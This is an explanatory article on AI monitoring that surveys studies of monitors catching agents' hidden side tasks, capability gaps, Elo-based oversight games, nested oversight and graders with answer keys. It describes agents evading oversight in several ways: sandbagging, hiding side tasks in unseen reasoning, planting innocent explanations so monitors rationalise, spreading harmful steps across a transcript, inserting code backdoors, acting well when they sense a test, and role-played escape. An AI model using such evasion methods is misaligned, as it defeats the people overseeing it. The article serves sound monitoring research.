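# Measuring the capability gap that matters for AI monitoring

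## What does an AI monitor do, and how can it fail?

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads the record of what another AI model, the agent, has done and estimates how likely it is that something went wrong. The agent writes code, runs commands on a computer, looks things up and reports back. Agents produce far more work than people can read, so developers have the monitor read most of it and show humans only the few cases that look worst. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic already run such monitors on their own models. The misbehaviour these monitors look for ranges from working around a restriction to deliberate sabotage, such as switching off a safety check or doing poor work on purpose.

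AI monitors miss things, and they may miss more as agents become more capable relative to them. But an agent can be more capable than its monitor in several ways, and it isn't obvious which of them matters.

### From transcript to human reviewer

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, built a prototype evaluation called SHUSHCAST that runs the process on a small scale. The agent gets a main task, such as getting a small language model to reveal a secret. It also gets a side task, such as downloading and running a program that searches a Linux computer for security holes, which it must finish without alerting the monitor. The transcript of the run contains the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it sends to the computer), their results and sometimes the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. METR gives the monitor the main task and the transcript, but not the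 instruction about the side task.

A monitor's designers choose how much of the transcript it sees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, distinguishes between monitors that read only the agent's reasoning, those that read only its actions and outputs, and those that read everything.

METR asks the monitor whether the agent pursued anything other than its assigned task, and tells it not to flag behaviour that the task calls for, even hacking. The monitor writes a short review and ends it with a suspicion score, a number between 0 and 1. The scale varies between set-ups, and *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) uses 0 to 100. A higher score always means that misbehaviour is more likely.

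A score triggers nothing until someone picks a threshold, the score above which a transcript goes to a human. METR picks it by giving the agent the main task alone, scoring these innocent runs, and setting the threshold so that 5% of them land above it. The resulting number can be surprisingly low. For one pairing of monitor and agent it was 0.12, so a score of 0.2, which sounds like an all-clear, would have sent the transcript to review. (Whether 0.12 really means a 12% chance of misbehaviour is a matter of calibration, the agreement between scores and actual frequencies.)

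Finally, a person reads the flagged transcript, works out what the agent did and decides whether to act. This often happens after the agent has finished. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that late detection is still useful when people can reverse the damage, or when the damage is small compared with the value of catching the agent's misbehavior.

### One day of transcripts

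Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, and ten of them are harmful, meaning that they contain misbehaviour. The prevalence, the share of all transcripts that are harmful, is then 0.01%. The audit budget is the number of transcripts that humans can review. If the company's reviewers can read 100 a day, the budget is 0.1% of the total. For comparison, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 a week by hand.

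If the reviewers picked their 100 transcripts at random, they would come across a harmful one about once every hundred days. So the monitor scores everything, and the reviewers take the 100 highest scores. (Taking the top 100 amounts to setting the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score.) On an invented but plausible day, the result might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
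|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 94 | 99,896 | 99,990 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The other four are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, here 94 out of 99,990, or just under 0.1%. Some papers use different names. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for monitors, reports a "miss rate", which is one minus the catch rate, and calls the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate".

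Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on prevalence. Researchers can therefore measure both on test sets where prevalence is very different from that in real traffic. Yang and colleagues pair each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless counterpart, so half of their test set is harmful. But the reviewers' workload depends heavily on prevalence. In the example, the 5% false-positive rate that METR uses would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day, fifty times what the reviewers can read.

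The two rates also pull against each other. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful transcripts and flags more harmless ones. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore define a good monitor by a constrained problem:

$$\max \ \Pr[s > q \mid \text{harmful}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[s > q \mid \text{harmless}] \le \alpha$$

Here *s* is the suspicion score, *q* is the threshold and α is the highest false-positive rate that the reviewers can handle, about 0.001 in the example. The goal is to catch as much as possible without flagging more than the reviewers can read.

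Researchers often want a single number that doesn't depend on any threshold, and they usually use the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5, and one that scores every harmful transcript above every harmless one gets 1.

AUC averages over the whole ranking, but the reviewers only see the top of it, so a monitor with a higher AUC can catch far fewer harmful transcripts. If a monitor ranks all ten harmful transcripts below 1,000 harmless ones and above the rest, its AUC is 0.99, but the reviewers find nothing because the 1,000 harmless transcripts fill the queue. A monitor that ranks six harmful transcripts at the very top and scores the other four no better than chance has an AUC of only about 0.8, yet it produces the results in the table above.

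### Four kinds of miss

The four misses in the table could have quite different causes, and a stronger monitor would not cure all of them.

Sometimes the evidence is not in the transcript. One of METR's side tasks is to count the fruits in a list of 16 items and write down the answer. An agent can do the counting in hidden reasoning, so that the transcript shows only a number appearing in a notes file. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is hard to detect for the same reason. OpenAI points out that a monitor that sees only a model's actions can hardly tell whether the model did badly on purpose or lacked the ability. An agent might also act somewhere that nobody records. A more capable monitor would help little in these cases, because it can't see the missing information either. The developer has to record more, or show the monitor more of what it already records.

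In other cases, the monitor overlooks evidence that is in the transcript. METR gives an example in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, served as monitor. The transcript plainly showed the command that downloaded the program for finding security holes, but GPT-4 Turbo concluded that the agent had pursued only its assigned task and gave a score of 0.0. Evidence is easier to overlook in a long transcript, and easier still when it is spread across several steps. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe an agent that writes a file, makes it executable much later, and runs it later still, only once some fallback condition occurs. Each step looks harmless by itself, and a monitor may notice one or two without connecting the whole sequence. Following a benchmark called MonitoringBench, Ben-Levi and colleagues count this "partial detection" as a separate failure, but it can be grouped here because the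 monitor missed the connection that made the steps harmful.

A monitor can also notice the evidence and excuse it. In another of METR's examples, the agent had again run the program that looks for security holes. The monitor, GPT-4o, mentioned this in its review but reasoned that the agent might just have been trying every way to get the secret it was supposed to extract, and did not flag the run. Ben-Levi and colleagues call this rationalisation. Some of it is unavoidable, because agents do odd things for innocent reasons all the time and a monitor that accepted no explanations would flag nearly everything. It becomes a problem when the agent supplies the explanation itself, in a code comment or a log message, and the monitor accepts it without question.

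Finally, the monitor may detect signs of the behaviour but still score it below the threshold. METR found a few such cases with GPT-5 as the monitor, where the scores fell just below the threshold on side tasks that included this same program. These misses depend more directly on the audit budget than the others do. With the same monitor scores, reviewers will read a harmful transcript ranked 140th in the day's queue if they can manage 200 transcripts, but not if they can manage only 100.

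Excusing and under-scoring are hard to tell apart. A monitor that gives some weight to an innocent explanation will probably assign a middling score, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which failure occurred. The reader has to check the monitor's written review, which helps only if it reflects what drove the score.

### Why the monitor may be the weaker model

Cost is one reason not to replace an overmatched monitor with the best available model. The monitor has to read what the agent writes, often all of it, so a monitor as large as the agent can add a lot to the bill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all of the model's tool-using traffic and mentions "significant compute cost". Yang and colleagues took the price of running monitors as given when they designed their benchmark, and mostly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output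 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Trust is the other reason, and it would apply even if computing were free. A monitor that shared an agent's hidden aims could give the agent's actions low suspicion scores. When a developer first deploys its most capable model, its only equally capable monitor is another copy of that model, and if the agent is untrustworthy, the copy probably is too. The developer has at least had time to gain some confidence in an older model. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models to conduct and score safety tests of the newer Opus 4.6. In a February 2026 risk report, the company said it based its confidence in those older models mainly on dozens of hours of human review of their outputs, and partly on Opus 4.5's consistent behaviour in real use.

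Researchers call this arrangement trusted monitoring. As Ben-Levi and colleagues state, it assumes that the monitor is aligned and reliable, while the agent may be pursuing a hidden objective. In exchange for a monitor it can trust, the developer knowingly accepts a capability gap, which is a measured difference in ability between agent and monitor. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to monitor the more capable Mythos Preview, and OpenAI used the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in its main tests of how easy GPT-6 Astra is to monitor.

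### What a gap measure is for

A developer that accepts a weaker monitor needs to know how much weaker the monitor can safely be. Ideally it would measure the catch rate directly, but that requires harmful transcripts like the ones a misbehaving agent would really produce. Real examples are rare, and the ones a developer writes or elicits for a test may be clumsier than what a future agent would try. A gap measure would partly avoid this problem. The developer would test the monitor and the agent separately before deployment, then use the results to predict whether the monitor is too weak for that agent. If it is, the developer can look for a stronger monitor, pay for more human review or restrict what the agent may do.

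METR similarly argues that measuring monitors could help decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. OpenAI has gone further and said that it will not accept a loss of monitorability (how readily a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour) past some limit, unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. The usefulness of such a limit depends on whether it is set on the right quantity.

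There are four main candidates for that quantity.

The broadest kind of gap between an agent and its monitor is in general capability. One way to measure general capability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If an agent had a horizon of eight hours and its monitor had a horizon of two, the ratio would be four. Misses should become more common as that ratio grows, whatever the subject of the work.

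Task expertise is the monitor's own ability at the kind of task it is watching. If task expertise is what matters, a monitor will miss sabotage in work it could not do itself, even when it is the stronger model overall, because it can't tell a necessary step from a strange one.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing or watching it. On this account, the dangerous agent is one that can work out when it is being monitored and what the monitor covers. The monitor's misses would then cluster where its coverage is thin. An agent that recognised a test could also behave well during it, making the monitor look more effective than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has coverage gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict.

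Concealment skill is the agent's ability to make completed misbehaviour look ordinary to a monitor. If it is a distinct skill, two agents with the same time horizon could get past the same monitor at very different rates, and a developer who had measured only general capability would not expect the difference.

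## Do general capability scores predict missed misbehaviour?

General capability scores predict missed misbehaviour only roughly. They are the most convenient way to measure the gap between a monitor and an agent, because developers and outside testers already score every major model on broad tests. Across large differences in capability, stronger monitors catch more and stronger agents get away with more. However, miss rates can vary widely between kinds of work even when the difference in scores is the same, and the scores are little help in comparing monitors that score about the same. A developer therefore can't tell whether a monitor is strong enough for an agent just by comparing their published scores.

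### Time horizons and uncaught side tasks

The most direct test is the SHUSHCAST study, which METR published in January 2026. METR combined six main tasks with nine side tasks. The main tasks range from looking up how many votes Austrians cast in an election, which took a person about two minutes, to a machine-learning exercise of several hours. Most side tasks are quick. METR estimates one minute for copying a line of text into a file and two minutes for installing a software package with a known security hole. Only one, a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, takes much longer, at about two hours. The monitors ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. METR set its 5% threshold separately for each pairing of agent and monitor, so a monitor couldn't look better just by flagging more.

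METR tracked the share of runs in which the agent finished the side task and the monitor did not flag the run. This share was lower for monitors with longer time horizons and higher for agents with longer horizons. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, the share also rose with the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's. METR plots this trend but gives no coefficient or formula in the text, so the study provides no way to convert a ratio of four, say, into an expected miss rate.

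The correlation also doesn't show that the ratio is the right quantity. Even if misses depended only on the monitor, the ratio would still correlate with them, because a weak monitor makes the ratio large. A plain ratio also assumes that agent and monitor capability matter equally. METR's separate trends for agents and monitors suggest that both matter, but not that they matter equally.

Some of the agents' trend has nothing to do with getting past a monitor. Imagine an agent that finishes the side task in half its runs, against a monitor that misses 40% of the finished ones. The uncaught share is 20%. If a stronger agent finishes 90% and the monitor still misses 40% of those, the share rises to 36%, although the agent is no better at hiding. (METR also looked at completed side tasks alone, which bears on whether hiding is a separate skill.)

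Older agents such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had another handicap. They have no separate reasoning stage, so any planning they did went into text the monitor could read, and they often mentioned their hidden task there. Newer agents such as GPT-5 could plan in reasoning that METR withheld from the monitor. Because newer agents also have longer time horizons, the trend partly reflects whether an agent could reason out of the monitor's sight. METR acknowledges the problem and suggests giving the older models a hidden scratchpad in future.

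The results are noisy too. With about 120 innocent runs, a 5% threshold depends on the six highest-scoring ones, and METR's confidence intervals for single pairs were about 50 percentage points wide in the worst cases. Nobody had trained or tuned the agents to hide side tasks, and most did it badly. Only a small minority of runs showed an interesting concealment strategy. METR expects that better prompting or training could improve the agents substantially and might change the trends. It also found no convincing link between the length of a task and how easily monitors caught the agent, which isn't surprising with so few tasks.

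### What the monitor can read

Besides capability, access to the agent's reasoning affected catch rates. When METR showed the monitors GPT-5's reasoning as well as its actions, the average catch rate rose 28 percentage points, from 52% to 80%. These figures come from METR's July 2026 correction, but the study's opening summary still gives a gain of "over 50 percentage points". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only six points, from 72% to 78%. Reasoning may have helped less there because METR had only summaries of it, although monitors were already catching Sonnet 4.5 fairly often without it.

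The 28-point gain came without a change in either model or in the ratio of their time horizons, which is a problem for predicting misses from the models' scores. METR found the relationship between the ratio and misses more complicated when reasoning was visible, partly because it had less data and partly because long reasoning made some transcripts too long for the older monitors to process. This happened in 23% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's monitoring runs. METR counted these cases as scores of zero, so the results don't distinguish a monitor that couldn't read a transcript from one that read it and saw nothing wrong.

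OpenAI similarly found that its newer, more capable models were harder to monitor, and that how much harder depended on what the monitor could read. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, describes the two GPT-6.2 models as generally harder to monitor than earlier ones at comparable reasoning settings, in tests where the models were not trying to evade anything. They wrote less reasoning, which gave the monitor less evidence. In some sabotage tests, they also evaded monitors that read only their reasoning more often than earlier models did. They rarely evaded monitors that saw the whole transcript.

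### From general ability to skill at one game

The effect of a capability gap also depends on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) offers a way to describe this variation by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which acts as the monitor, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles against every other model, and its win rates determine its two ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini.

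The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 24% when it trails by 200 points, and 9% when it trails by 400.

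These ratings describe skill at one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use the models' Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then propose that a model's game rating $E$ depends on its general Elo $g$ like this:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

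Below $g_1$, the model is not capable enough to play, and small improvements in general Elo don't change its game rating. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses, so further improvements don't raise its rating. Between the two, each extra point of general Elo adds α points of game rating. The slope α can be above or below 1, and it can differ between Guards and Houdinis in the same game.

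Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game, which models played by writing programs. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Ratings in the game were flat among the weakest models, then rose with general Elo, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit this curve, perhaps because Arena voters reward pleasant answers as well as capable ones.

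Monitoring performance also plateaus at the high end. In METR's fruit-counting side task, once a monitor can notice the number in the notes file, there is little else to find, so a stronger monitor will do no better.

### The same gap with different slopes

Suppose that in two games a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched when both have a general Elo of 1200. In the first game, general ability helps Guards a lot (a slope of 1) and Houdinis only a little (a slope of 0.2). In the second game the slopes are the other way round. These slopes are invented for illustration. Now keep the general gap at 200 points and compare a weaker pair of models with a stronger pair:

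| Guard's chance of winning | Guard 1200, Houdini 1400 | Guard 1400, Houdini 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard slope 1, Houdini slope 0.2 | 44% | 67% |
| Guard slope 0.2, Houdini slope 1 | 24% | 11% |

In the top left cell, the Houdini's 200-point lead in general Elo gives it only a 40-point lead in the game, so the Guard is slightly behind. In the cell below, the Houdini leads the game by the full 200 points. The right-hand column is more troubling for a gap measure. Both models have improved by 200 points, so the general Elo gap has not changed, yet the Guard is now ahead in one game and far behind in the other.

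On the sloped part of the curves, the general rule is

$$E_H - E_G = m_H\,\Delta + (m_H - m_G)(g_G - g_0)$$

where Δ is the general gap, $m_H$ and $m_G$ are the slopes for Houdinis and Guards, $g_G$ is the Guard's general Elo, and $g_0$ is the level at which two equally capable models are evenly matched. The second term disappears when the slopes are equal. Otherwise the outcome depends on how capable the models are as well as on how far apart they are.

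A ratio of time horizons has the same problem, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Using the ratio alone means assuming that an agent with an eight-hour horizon gets past a monitor with a two-hour horizon as often as an agent with an eight-minute horizon gets past a monitor with a two-minute one. METR's trend is compatible with this assumption but doesn't establish it.

### Slopes in four oversight games

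Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games, and found that they differ a great deal.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model, the Guard, judges. On three of the four question sets, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, since each faced an opponent arguing the other side. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, extra capability helped little in either role.

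In Mafia, a party game, five villagers talk and vote to work out which player is secretly trying to eliminate them. Models with higher general ability played both sides better, and ability helped the villagers more.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to real monitoring. The Houdini takes a working program and inserts a hidden flaw that produces a wrong answer on one chosen input but still passes the program's ordinary tests. The Guard reads the code and decides whether it contains a backdoor. Guards had the advantage at the start, and even the strongest Houdinis hardly got past the weakest Guards more than half the time. But Houdinis improved steeply with general ability and Guards barely did. (The strongest Houdinis gained mainly by writing more backdoors that worked, which again bears on hiding as a separate skill.)

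Wargames is a role-play in which a fictional company's AI (the Houdini) tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor (the Guard) tries to stop it, and another model narrates the results. Guards did better as their general ability increased, while Houdinis did about the same. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from actually escaping, so this game is the weakest guide to practice.

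If Backdoor Code is representative of sabotage in software, a developer who upgrades the agent and the monitor together, keeping the capability gap constant, will gradually miss more sabotage. The evidence that it is representative is weak. The programs were single files from a set of competition problems, the backdoors were often obvious to a person, and the models misbehaved because they were instructed to.

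### Overseeing in steps

A developer might try to avoid a large gap by crossing it in small steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the model the developer wants to use. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

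Splitting a capability gap into smaller steps makes each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. This kind of nesting therefore helps only when the game already favours the overseer. With a gap of 400 points and both slopes equal to 1, a single step succeeds 9% of the time if equally capable Guards and Houdinis are evenly matched. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or about 6% together. If Guards instead have a 400-point head start, a single step succeeds half the time, and two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Using three steps lowers the combined rate to 56%.

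For each of their games, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps and the resulting chance of success at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Effect of general ability on Guards | Effect on Houdinis | Nested success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improves them | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improves them | Improves them less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves them slightly | Improves them a lot | 10.0% |
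| Wargames | Improves them | Almost none | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, mostly because a judge who flips a coin picks the right side half the time. Its 51.7% is barely better than guessing, whereas a random player almost never wins the other three games. Wargames has the lowest success rate, even though its slopes favour the overseer, because its Guards start too far behind for their faster improvement to close the gap. Predicting missed misbehaviour from a general capability gap therefore requires a starting level as well as two slopes, and a developer would have to measure all three for the work in question.

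These percentages are also extrapolations. The 14 models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. All four figures assume that the fitted lines continue well past the data without reaching a plateau. They illustrate how much the game matters, but they are not reliable estimates of the odds of controlling a real system.

### Catching more by flagging more

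Another weakness of Backdoor Code as a test of monitors is that the Guard wins whenever it flags a backdoored program but is not penalised for flagging a clean one. A Guard that flagged every program would catch every backdoor and earn an excellent rating, but its reviewers would have more false alarms than they could handle.

In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues had 22 models give a yes-or-no verdict on harmful responses and their harmless counterparts. Miss rates ran from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. For example, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed few harmful responses but flagged harmless ones moderately often, while Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, missed many harmful responses and flagged relatively few harmless ones. Ranking the models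 by catch rate alone would therefore partly measure how readily they flag responses in general.

The trade-off between missed misbehaviour and false alarms is only moderate, so models also differ in skill. Grok-4-Fast and GLM-4.7 did comparatively well on both measures, while many models did worse on both than at least one competitor. Size did not reliably predict performance. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were both among the worst for false alarms. Two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 differed markedly in how much they missed, and the one built to reason before answering missed less.

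Yang and colleagues did not compare their results with general capability scores, and all the monitors read the same responses, so the benchmark can't show how misses grow as an agent becomes more capable than its monitor. It does show that a monitor's miss rate can change a great deal without the model becoming more capable. Yang and colleagues trained the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on that kind of code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the same training raised its miss rate to 86% on coding tasks where the misbehaviour was specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored. Even after training on every category at once, the model still missed 70% of the specification gaming it had not seen before, compared with 49% with no training.

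The untrained models' performance also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Open violations of safety rules or permissions were easiest for them to catch. They more often missed cases where a hint in the prompt had steered a model to a wrong answer, although they raised few false alarms on those. A general score gives each model a single number, so it can't show that a monitor is good at catching one kind of misbehaviour and poor at catching another.

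### Strong models that judge poorly

METR's monitors looked for behaviour unrelated to the assigned task, which a capable reader can often spot. Other kinds of review require judging whether work is good, and general capability has been a much worse predictor of performance on those.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them. A monitor faces a similar difficulty when an agent does research badly on purpose, because it has to judge another model's work without an answer key. However, picking the better proposal is not the same task as catching sabotage.

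Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

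The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other 18 models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the top scorers on general tests of agents.

With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models, and a result below 50% may well be bad luck. Fable 5's lead could also be luck, because if 19 models all guessed, there would be roughly an even chance that the best of them reached 60%. Some evidence for the lead is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, while the other models they tested this way did not consistently improve.

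The labels are also open to question. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for a batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, plus an hour to discuss them. Their preferences might be different if they had a week for each proposal.

Some of the models' failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Better prompting might fix these faults, so the low scores don't prove that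 the models lack the underlying ability. But a developer who chose one of these models as a reviewer because of its general scores would still have got a reviewer with these faults.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compares 11 models' scores on TASTE-BENCH, a separate benchmark with a confusingly similar name, with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing software bugs. In TASTE-BENCH, a model sees a partly finished task and two possible ways to continue, and picks the better one. The correlation between the two sets of scores is positive but very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 (almost no relationship) to 0.89 (a very close one). For the engineering questions alone, where coding skill should help most, the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.79. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified and second on TASTE-BENCH, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on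 SWE-bench Verified and tenth on TASTE-BENCH.

A high general score doesn't guarantee good results in ordinary professional work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

### How far to trust a general score

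A general score is most useful for ruling monitors out. For example, it is enough to show that GPT-4 Turbo, which overlooked a plain download command in METR's study, is too weak to monitor a current agent. A general score also gives a developer a reason to retest the old monitor after replacing the agent with a much more capable one. METR's results are good grounds for expecting more misses in that case, although they don't show how many more.

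General scores are less useful for choosing between two reasonably strong monitors. The difference in their scores may matter less than a better prompt or access to the agent's reasoning, and a comparison of nine monitors, discussed later, found that they did not rank by capability. The developer has to test both on transcripts from the work they will monitor, at the same false-positive rate.

With enough such tests, the gap in general capability could become a usable predictor for that one kind of work. The developer would pair several agents with several monitors, choosing models with widely varying general capability, and fit separate slopes for the two roles as Engels and colleagues did. The fit might give a fair estimate for a new agent slightly stronger than those already tested, but the developer would still have to guess for a much stronger agent or a different kind of work.

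## Does a monitor need to be good at the task it watches?

Being good at the task helps a monitor, but it is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. Models judge work better when they could have done it themselves, but much of that advantage disappears when a less able model has the correct answer or a rule for what to look for. A monitor that does the task well can still describe misbehaviour accurately and fail to flag it.

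The argument for expertise is that a monitor needs it to tell honest mistakes from cheating. Suppose an agent matching a company's orders against its delivery records reports every order as complete, although half the entries are wrong. It may have misread the records, or it may have skipped the work and marked the orders complete anyway. To tell which, the monitor has to know which records belong to which order and what a proper entry looks like. Without that knowledge, it can either flag every bad result, leaving reviewers to sort through many honest mistakes, or excuse them all and miss the cheating.

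However, checking a task can be much easier than doing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them together to confirm the answer. Some misbehaviour is also visible without expertise. A monitor in METR's study didn't need to know machine learning to see that an agent had downloaded a program for finding security holes.

### Checking is easier than doing, up to a point

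*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which checking can be easier than doing the task. People and models may recognise a fact they can't recall, confirm a solution they couldn't have found, or appreciate writing they couldn't have produced. A monitor may need all three abilities, for example to confirm that a command does what the agent claims, that a result follows from the data, and that a research plan is sensible. Judging quality looks the least promising, because most models in the *TASTE* study judged research proposals no better than chance.

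Models can check some facts that they cannot yet state. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, they kept the ability to confirm it for longer. But after training on a changed answer to a fact, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one too. A monitor in that state could approve a security setting that experts had since found to be unsafe.

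Checking a chain of reasoning is harder. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and logic, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Overall, the models that solved more problems were better judges. At medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear, with correlations above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, however, the judges' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard problems in the other two subjects, accuracy hardly rose with problem-solving ability.

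This is partly because the judge models tend to check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, so when their own answer is wrong, they reject correct solutions. On the hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own answer. A monitor making the same error would raise a false alarm about good work.

Accepting a wrong solution is equivalent to a miss, and how often judges did this depended more on which model had written the solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. A monitor's catch rate can therefore fall as the agent improves, even if the monitor's expertise stays the same. These errors were not deliberate,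 though, and deliberate ones might be easier or harder to spot.

### Graders with an answer key

Research on models that grade answers gives the clearest evidence that expertise matters. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 from an existing benchmark of mathematics and reasoning. Human experts marked six models' answers as right or wrong. The researchers then compared five models' grading with the experts', separating the questions each grader had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

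The table shows how well two of the graders agreed with the experts about which of two answers was correct. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

| Grader | Answer key | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.65 | 0.21 |
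| Qwen 2.5 7B | Expert's answer | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without an expert's answer to refer to, both graders did far worse on the questions they couldn't answer themselves. The expert's answer helped more than it should have if those questions were simply harder to grade. Krumdick and colleagues also found that the small Qwen model with expert answers could grade better than GPT-4o without them.

The key has to be right, though. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the graders' agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with a plausible but wrong one. On questions it couldn't answer, GPT-4o graded less accurately when it used its own answer as the key (0.16) than when it had no key (0.30). This suggests that redoing an agent's work could make a monitor less accurate when it can't do the task itself.

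Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found much the same with newer models and 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Given the marking guidance, cheap models awarded nearly the same marks as leading ones. On twelve of the questions, Lin then removed the detailed criteria, which made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answers as well, the share of variation in marks that reflected real differences between answers fell from 0.89 to 0.63. The marks still separated good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that the graders could work out themselves, but good and bad answers got similar marks on questions that depended on the official answers. Lin writes that without those answers, "grading turns back into answering". No human marked the exam answers, so the study measures the graders' consistency more than their accuracy.

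A developer might instead compare some of an inexpert grader's marks with human ones and correct for the grader's average bias. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, such a correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

A monitor rarely has the correct answer to check against, because a developer who already had it would hardly need the agent. Monitoring also differs from grading because an agent can reach a wrong result honestly or cheat to get one that looks right.

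### Telling cheating from failure

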